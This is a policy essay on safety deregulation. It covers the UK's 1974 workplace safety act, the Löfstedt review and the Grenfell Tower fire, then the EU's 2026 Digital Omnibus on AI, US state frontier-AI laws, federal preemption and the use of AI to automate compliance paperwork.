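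The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means an employer must take a precaution unless it would be grossly out of proportion to the risk. Codes of practice describe accepted methods, and an employer who uses a different method may have to show that it works as well. The act merged most of the inspectorates into what is now the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and let inspectors order dangerous work to stop at once. Officials replaced the older rules over decades.

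Löfstedt reports that deaths from accidents at work fell from 651 in 1974 to 171 in 2010/11. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* gives the latest figure as 126, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers. The true fall is probably larger, because the figures before 1981 left out the self-employed.

Part of the decline came from people moving out of factories and mines into safer jobs. Löfstedt cites HSE research that attributed 24 percent of one decade's fall in the death rate to this shift. The death rate fell by 38 percent between 1999/2000 and 2009/10. If the 24 percent applies to that fall, better management, technology, enforcement and law would account for the remaining 29 or so percentage points. Changes in occupations explain about half of the fall in less serious injuries since 1986.

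The act changed enforcement at the same time as the rules, and many detailed European rules followed later. Britain had no comparison group that kept the old system, so nobody can say how many lives the merger itself saved. Unions initially feared that a general duty would weaken protection, but the number of fatal accidents gives no sign that it did.

These figures also leave out most work-related deaths. HSE estimates that past exposure to dust and chemicals causes about 13,000 deaths a year, roughly a hundred times the number of fatal accidents. These diseases can take decades to develop, so the harm from a mistake in today's dust rules could go unnoticed until the 2050s.

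### Löfstedt's review

In 2011, during a general campaign against red tape, the British government asked Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor who studies risk, to look for workplace safety rules it could cut. He counted about 200 sets of regulations, far fewer than in 1972, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same rules. He concluded there was no case for radically changing the law.

Löfstedt found that much of the excess paperwork came from how businesses applied the rules. Companies were writing long risk assessments covering every conceivable hazard, "sometimes at the expense of controlling the significant risks in their workplace". Some did so on the advice of consultants, and others because they feared losing a lawsuit without complete records. Small companies often couldn't tell what "reasonably practicable" required. Replacing 500 sets of detailed rules with general duties had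 therefore replaced some of the detail in the law with paperwork in the workplace.

He also cited a government study in which about 5 percent of the regulations accounted for 77 percent of the administrative cost. If that is right, deleting the other 95 percent would remove less than a quarter of the cost. The most expensive requirement was the risk assessment, which he wanted to keep in a simpler form.

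Löfstedt proposed repealing only a few regulations. One set, on construction helmets, duplicated a later rule. Others dealt with old celluloid film. Another required companies to notify HSE of tower cranes, though the official assessment had found no measurable benefit. He also recommended merging the rules for particular industries, which would reduce the number of sets of regulations by about 35 percent without reducing protection. By April 2013 the total was due to be about 10 percent lower, according to Brightmine's *Löfstedt*. He warned that constant changes could burden businesses as much as the rules did, because people had to keep learning new versions.

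His evidence was uneven because he had about six months, couldn't examine every regulation, and found few independent studies of how any of them affected injuries. But he asked whether each rule he examined made anyone safer. Sunset clauses and regulatory budgets don't require officials to answer that question.

### The Grenfell Tower fire

On June 14, 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment finished the year before had covered the building in panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in 2024, describes in detail how a regulatory budget affected a safety rule.

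After a fire killed six people in 2009 at Lakanal House, another London block, the coroner asked the government in 2013 to review its fire safety guidance, Approved Document B, so that it was clear about how fire spreads over outside walls. One paragraph of the guidance restricted combustible "filler" material on tall buildings. Brian Martin, the official who had helped to write it, meant it to cover the cores of panels like those later used at Grenfell, but many people in the industry didn't read it that way.

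The coroner wanted a fairly small change, but the department promised a new edition of the whole document in 2016 or 2017. By then Britain's regulatory budget had moved from one-in, one-out to one-in, two-out, and it covered guidance as well as regulations.

The budget discouraged officials from even clarifying the existing rule. They believed any new wording would count as a cost, because builders would have to spend time reading it. But confusion over the existing wording was dangerous and also wasted builders' time.

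Looking for rules to cut also took up staff time. Anthony Burd, who led the technical team until the end of 2013, said it spent an "inordinate amount of time" on deregulation while it was losing staff. A review of housing standards, which came out of the government's campaign against red tape, then occupied much of the division. It did not cover fire safety, ran five months late and delayed the work on Approved Document B.

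In the summer of 2015, officials merged the fire guidance into an even larger review of building rules. They hoped that savings elsewhere would offset any new fire requirement and make ministers more likely to approve it. The merger pushed the expected completion back to 2019. Ministers never got the option of fixing the urgent part first, and the officials didn't make clear in their proposal that some of the delayed work concerned people's lives.

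In February 2016 Nick Jenkins, a director of a cladding company, told Martin that panels in common use didn't meet the guidance for tall buildings. Jenkins called the situation a grave concern and asked for a meeting. Martin replied that the guidance was "not really all that ambiguous" and didn't tell his superiors. The guidance was still unclear when Grenfell Tower caught fire sixteen months later.

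The former ministers mostly denied that the budget had caused any of this. Eric Pickles, who ran the department until 2015, said it was "ludicrous" to think that the policy covered building regulations. The inquiry rejected his evidence because documents from the time contradicted it. In letters to colleagues, Pickles had sought clearance from deregulation committees for changes to those regulations. In May 2013, the month he replied to the coroner, he criticized the Welsh government for adding to the burden on builders by requiring sprinklers in new homes.

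Officials could have asked for an exemption, but none did. They thought the political climate would make one hard to get. The government exempted fire safety rules only after the fire.

The officials had an obvious interest in blaming the policy, and some of their failures had little to do with it. The inquiry called the department complacent in the four years after Lakanal House, and the regulatory budget began only about halfway through that period. Martin also gave ministers a misleading account of what the coroner wanted. Stanley's *MHCLG and Grenfell* (2022) notes that building regulation was never among the department's top twenty priorities, so the department might have moved slowly even without a budget. Housing Today's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry* reports that the inquiry also blamed dishonest manufacturers and careless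 builders. Clearer guidance in 2014 might not have stopped people willing to ignore it.

The documents establish that the deregulation policy delayed a specific safety improvement, and how it did so. That is better evidence than there is for most of the complaints about paperwork, although nobody can show that the tower would have survived without the policy.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found responsibility for construction too scattered and proposed merging it under a single regulator that answers to one minister. The UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On* reports that the government accepted all 58 of the inquiry's recommendations but expected to need at least four years to carry them out.

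### What each tool does when time runs out

All these tools take staff time, and officials rarely have enough. A good way to compare them is therefore to look at what happens to a useful rule when nobody reviews it.

| Tool | How it chooses what to remove | If nobody examines a useful rule |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | By date | The rule disappears |
| Expiry with easy renewal | By an official's judgment, often a quick one | The rule usually continues, along with the useless ones |
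| Budget by number or cost | By what an agency can most easily give up | The rule may go in exchange for a new one, or wait years for an update |
| Merger into general duties | By a review of the whole system | The old rule stays until somebody replaces it |
| Review of the evidence for each rule | By its likely effect on safety | The rule continues |

Automatic expiry and regulatory budgets remove rules regardless of what they do, unless somebody adds a test of each rule's effects. Texas has separate staff study each agency before the vote, and British Columbia used a checklist. A budget is also less dangerous if it covers only paperwork, as in Canada, and if clarifying a rule doesn't count as adding one. A safety exemption helps only if officials know about it and expect to get it.

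Reviews like Löfstedt's are the best at telling useful rules from useless ones, but they favor rules whose benefits are easy to count. The requirement to notify HSE of tower cranes failed his test because nobody could measure its benefit. Cranes seldom collapse, so even a useful requirement could easily have failed. Reviewers therefore need to ask how a rule is supposed to work as well as what it has prevented.

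## Trimming and merging AI rules

The European Union started trimming its AI rules before most of them had taken effect. In June 2026 it approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act in 43 numbered points. The European Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. National governments gave final approval on June 29, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on July 27.

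The Omnibus is mainly about *high-risk systems*, the AI Act's term for AI that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. These include standalone software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and safety components of products such as medical devices and elevators. The Omnibus barely changes the duties on frontier developers, who build the most capable models, so it gives them little relief.

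### Delays and real removals

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones some duties, weakens or merges others, and adds a ban.

| Subject | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Delay |
| High-risk AI in products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | Delay |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | Delay |
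| National test environments for new AI ("sandboxes") | August 2026 | August 2, 2027 | Delay |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it | Weaker duty |
| Technical documents from companies slightly too large to count as small | Full version | Simplified form | Lighter duty |
| AI in machinery | AI Act and machinery law | Mostly machinery law, with AI requirements still to come | Merger |
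| Sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems that make them, from December 2, 2026 | Addition |

For some products, the delay works as a permanent exemption. A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. For example, a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply under the old date, but the company can now sell the same version indefinitely. If public authorities use the tool, it has to comply by August 2030. The exemption matters more for equipment that companies sell unchanged for a decade than for software that they rebuild every year.

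The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, but any system whose failure would endanger people still does. This removes duties where they were least likely to protect anyone, provided manufacturers correctly judge what harm a failure could cause.

Several other changes let companies reuse work. An organization that has assessed how a system affects personal data can refer to that assessment when it examines the system's effects on people's rights. A system that meets the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement where the two overlap. A testing body seeking approval under several laws can apply once if those laws allow it. These changes are the easiest part of the Omnibus to defend because they cut overhead without removing a check.

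The Omnibus also contains a broader equivalence clause. By August 2027, the European Commission must identify cases where product laws, such as those on medical devices or toys, protect people at least as well as a particular duty in the AI Act. It can then limit that duty, but only if overall protection doesn't fall. Officials must therefore compare what two rules achieve, which a budget based on the number of rules doesn't require. The clause's value will depend on how carefully they compare them, and they have about a year to cover many kinds of product.

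Simplifying the law has also created a lot of work. The Commission must now write guidelines on applying the AI Act together with product laws, guidance on monitoring products after sale, a simplified documentation form and new requirements for machinery. Companies will have to learn all of these before they save any time.

### One supervisor for many AI products

The most important change for frontier developers is that the European AI Office becomes the only authority enforcing the AI Act for AI systems when the same company or corporate group also developed the underlying model, as with a developer's own chatbot. The Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including banks, police, courts and critical infrastructure.

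If one of these systems is high-risk and causes a serious incident, the company files a single report with the AI Office, which passes the information to the relevant national authority. The AI Office can also enter a company's premises in the EU, demand access to its systems and impose daily penalties if the company refuses to cooperate.

The disadvantage is that national authorities can no longer act alone when they think the AI Office has missed something. They can ask it to step in, and it has up to four months to say whether it will. In American bank supervision, merging or rotating examiners turned out to be a way of losing the stricter one, and nobody knows yet whether the AI Office will be stricter than the national authorities would have been. The Omnibus requires the office to have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. Without more funding,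 the merger will give more duties to an office that may already be too small.

### Machinery and the gap that workers fear

Without the Omnibus, a manufacturer that put high-risk AI in a machine would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. The Omnibus removes most of the AI Act's direct requirements for these machines. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery law, on matters such as testing, record keeping and serious incidents. These requirements must apply by August 2, 2028.

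Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves workers without clear protection. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency braking fails to recognize a person. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They worry that the Commission will copy only a weakened version of the AI Act's safeguards into the machinery law. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on technical standards written for the AI Act, but standards can't create a duty that the law leaves out.

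The dates weaken part of this complaint. The AI Act's requirements for products had not started to apply, and after the delay they would have started on August 2, 2028 even without the move. If the Commission finishes on time, workers lose a year because of the delay, and the move adds nothing to that loss. The forklift's brakes would also still count as a safety component, since their failure would endanger people.

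Ståhl and Romani make a stronger case about what happens if the Commission is late. Rules for AI in other products will start automatically in 2028, but rules for machinery cannot start until the Commission acts. The legislators could have avoided this risk by keeping the AI Act's requirements for machinery until the replacement was ready.

### Critics who call the changes cosmetic

Vera Lúcia Raposo makes almost the opposite complaint in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calling the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that postponing them doesn't solve the problem. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that would give companies a predictable way to comply. A single standard may have to suit hospitals, schools and police, and may end up of little use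 to any of them. Few testing bodies are qualified to assess a product under several laws at once, so merging the assessments could achieve less than intended.

The Omnibus supports much of her diagnosis. Its introduction says that late standards and late national enforcement arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, puts more of the blame on national governments. She points out that companies can show compliance without the standards, but the law can't work without authorities to enforce it. If she is right, the extra sixteen months won't help unless governments use them to set up those authorities.

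Raposo's word "cosmetic" fits the new dates better than the rest of the law. Shared assessments and a single supervisor are real changes, even if they turn out to work badly, and she herself praises the ban on sexual images for closing a real gap.

Businesses are disappointed as well. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) describes Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the EU's wider simplification campaign, which has produced about a dozen omnibus bills since February 2025. Firms called the campaign too slow, too expensive and too complicated. They have an interest in asking for more cuts, but their complaint is also what we would expect if removing a rule takes as much procedure as adding one.

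### The single reporting point that became many

A separate bill, not yet law, would change the EU's rules on personal data, online tracking and cyber incidents. Member states agreed on their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February, and that the two sides can negotiate only after that.

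The Commission had proposed one website where companies would report incidents under laws on network security, personal data, financial companies, critical infrastructure and digital identity, according to Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting*. The member states rejected this and want a national reporting point in each country, plus a European information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Companies could still avoid duplicate reports within one country, but this is a smaller merger than the Commission intended.

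Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* notes that the proposal had not included AI incidents, so it may not help with them either. If thieves stole a model's weights together with customers' personal data, the developer could still have to report the stolen weights to the AI Office and the stolen data elsewhere.

In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's trade association, asks for a single incident-reporting point that includes the AI Act, with a common form and a common 72-hour deadline. It complains that the present mix of deadlines makes companies write premature updates when they should be fixing the incident. A common form seems clearly useful. The association also wants the 72 hours to start only when a company confirms an incident, which is riskier because a company could gain time by investigating slowly. Regulators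 could accept that trigger if they also limited how long confirmation may take.

Although the proposal is meant to improve regulation, the Commission made it without a comprehensive impact assessment, Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus*. Germany had wanted a study of the effects beforehand, and it voted against the member states' position together with Austria and Estonia. Turki also reports that the European Trade Union Institute, in a study, expects the proposal to weaken workers' data rights.

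### Equivalence clauses in the American state laws

The three American state laws on frontier AI also let compliance with one law count as compliance with another, but only in limited ways. Law firms describe the scope of these clauses differently, so the statutes are a safer starting point.

California's clause covers reports of critical safety incidents. The state's emergency agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal requirements, and breaking them also breaks California's law. The developer still has to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and send California its quarterly summaries.

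New York's legislature rewrote its law to match California's, so its clause probably has a similar reach. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if that standard also requires audits, so a federal law that only made companies publish their frameworks would not be enough. This condition protects the audit requirement, which is the one duty in the Illinois law that California and New York don't impose.

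For now, these clauses have little to apply to. The federal testing scheme is voluntary, and the White House had still not published its framework in September. Without the text, a state can hardly confirm that a federal requirement is as strict as its own.

The clauses also do little about duplication between the states. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours still has to report it to California, whose ordinary deadline is later. The states could agree to accept one common report, sent to all three agencies by the earliest deadline. No agency would learn of an incident later than it does now, and the developer would write one document instead of three. Audits would be harder to share, because California and New York would have to decide whether to accept an auditor approved under Illinois law.

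### Preemption

An equivalence clause leaves the state's law in place. If Congress later weakens the federal version, California can withdraw its recognition and enforce its own requirements again. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law, so states don't have that option.

Congress has argued about preempting state AI laws since at least 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The ban would have blocked state rules while putting little in their place.

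Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a different approach in a June 2026 draft that would restrict state AI laws for three years but also create federal audits. For a frontier developer, this could replace several sets of duties with one and add outside examination that California and New York don't require. Its effect on safety would depend on what the federal auditors did and which state duties disappeared.

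The three-year limit works like a sunset clause on preemption. If the federal system turned out to be weak, states could regulate again without first persuading Congress to repeal anything. But three years may be too short to test the federal system. The federal rules for reporting cyberattacks were still a draft more than three years after Congress ordered them. If AI audits took as long, the restriction on states could expire before the first federal audit, and developers might undergo neither state nor federal audits in the meantime.

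Congress could prevent a gap between state and federal rules by making each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement is in force. California's incident reports would continue until a federal agency was ready to receive them, and the Illinois audit would continue until federal auditors had started work. Developers would have to follow state rules for longer.

The FRONTIER Act keeps the idea of federal audits that override state ones, but Congress had not enacted preemption by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced. New York's law and most of the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027.

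### Duplicated documents and missed requirements

Merging rules could also help companies that don't know everything the rules require. A 2026 Canadian study of 15 organizations found both duplicated documents and missed requirements. Both problems could plausibly arise when a company gives each law its own team and forms. Several teams may describe the same risk assessment, while nobody notices a requirement that no team was assigned.

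Fifteen organizations are too few to show how common either problem is, and they face different laws from a frontier developer in California. The finding also concerns duplicated documents and missed requirements, not accidents. Still, it suggests a cheap first step that needs no new legislation. A company can list every duty, record which evidence satisfies it, and look for repeats and gaps. Regulators could publish such a list for the state and European rules so that each developer doesn't have to make its own.

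### Letting AI do the paperwork

AI may be the best technical way to reduce overhead. The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier start from the dilemma between regulating AI too early and too late. Much compliance work is reading, writing, testing and checking. AI systems are getting better at these tasks, so complying with the same rule should become cheaper.

O'Keefe and Frazier conclude that a legislature could pass a rule now and have it take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. This would reduce the risk of regulating too early. It could also help small companies, which can't spread a compliance lawyer's salary over billions of dollars in revenue.

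Such a trigger depends on the cost of compliance, which may have little to do with the danger. A model could become able to help someone build a weapon a year before AI could cheaply handle compliance with the rules meant to prevent it. The trigger therefore suits duties that are useful but not urgent, such as detailed record keeping, but is much less suited to emergency incident reports, which are worth having even if people must write them by hand.

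Some compliance tasks are already good candidates for automation. Software could take one technical account of an incident and draft the versions that California, New York, Illinois and the EU each require. It could also track the deadlines, and compare a new safety framework with the previous one to flag any promises that were dropped.

Other tasks resist it:

- A laboratory trial of whether a model helps beginners takes months, however quickly software can write up the results.
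- Somebody has to be answerable for a decision to release a model, and a signature from an AI system doesn't make anyone answerable.
- Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold may be a matter on which experts disagree, so there is no agreed answer to check the software against.
- An outside audit has to be independent, which is difficult if the auditor relies on the developer's own model.

We can put the last problem into the formula for layered checks. With five checks, an overhead of 8 percent per check and 5 percent of flaws that every check misses, the chance of releasing a dangerous model was 0.73 percent. If automation cut the overhead to 2 percent, the chance would fall to 0.58 percent. But checkers that all used the same AI system might share more blind spots, and the gain would disappear if the share of flaws that every check misses rose from 5 percent to about 6.4 percent.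 These numbers are still invented, but they show that a small loss of independence can cancel a large saving in work.

### When paperwork costs almost nothing

Making paperwork cheaper could also produce more box-ticking. In the earlier example of bank reports, a bank starts to report everything once the fine reaches roughly $13 million. If the cost of a report fell from $100 to $1, that threshold would fall to about $130,000. Fines that used to produce useful reports would then lead banks to file large numbers of useless ones.

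The same could happen to legislators. Companies now resist new documentation requirements partly because their staff would have to write the documents. If software can write each one in a minute, companies have less reason to object, and legislators have less reason to ask whether anyone needs it. Each document would add almost no overhead for the company, but regulators would still have to find the important sentences among many more documents.

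Using AI to read companies' filings would probably help regulators sort them, but it would not help much if the regulator's software and the company's software missed the same things. To guard against this, a regulator could have experts read a random sample of filings in full and compare their findings with the software's.

Automating safety reports can also remove a benefit of writing them. When Anthropic documented its safeguards against biological weapons, its staff learned where the safeguards were weakest by gathering the material. If an AI system had produced a convincing report overnight, the company would have saved weeks of work, but its engineers might not have found those weaknesses. Companies should therefore automate copying known facts between forms before they automate the thinking that a safety assessment is supposed to make people do.

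### Keeping weak rules to prepare for stronger ones

Supporters of light early rules argue that even a weak law is worth keeping before compliance is cheap, because it builds the capacity for a stronger one. A regulator that receives incident reports has a reason to hire people who understand them. Companies learn to keep records, and outside auditors have a reason to train staff. If a serious accident later persuades a legislature to act, these people and records will already exist, and it is much harder to create them in a hurry.

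The European delay is good evidence for this argument. The EU had written detailed duties for high-risk systems, but the standards and many of the enforcement arrangements weren't ready by the planned start date. A lighter set of rules two or three years earlier might have forced governments to appoint authorities and shown them which requirements were hard to apply. Illinois is trying something similar by starting its reporting duties a year before its audits.

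New York City's law on hiring software is evidence that a weak law can leave an agency as unprepared as before while giving the public the impression that somebody is in charge. After more than two years, the city was still missing most of the potential violations that state auditors found.

The case for keeping a weak AI rule depends on whether anyone is learning from it. California could show this by publishing how many specialists read its filings, what they have found, and which questions they now know to ask. If after two or three years it could report only how many documents it had received, the capacity argument would no longer justify keeping the rule in its present form.
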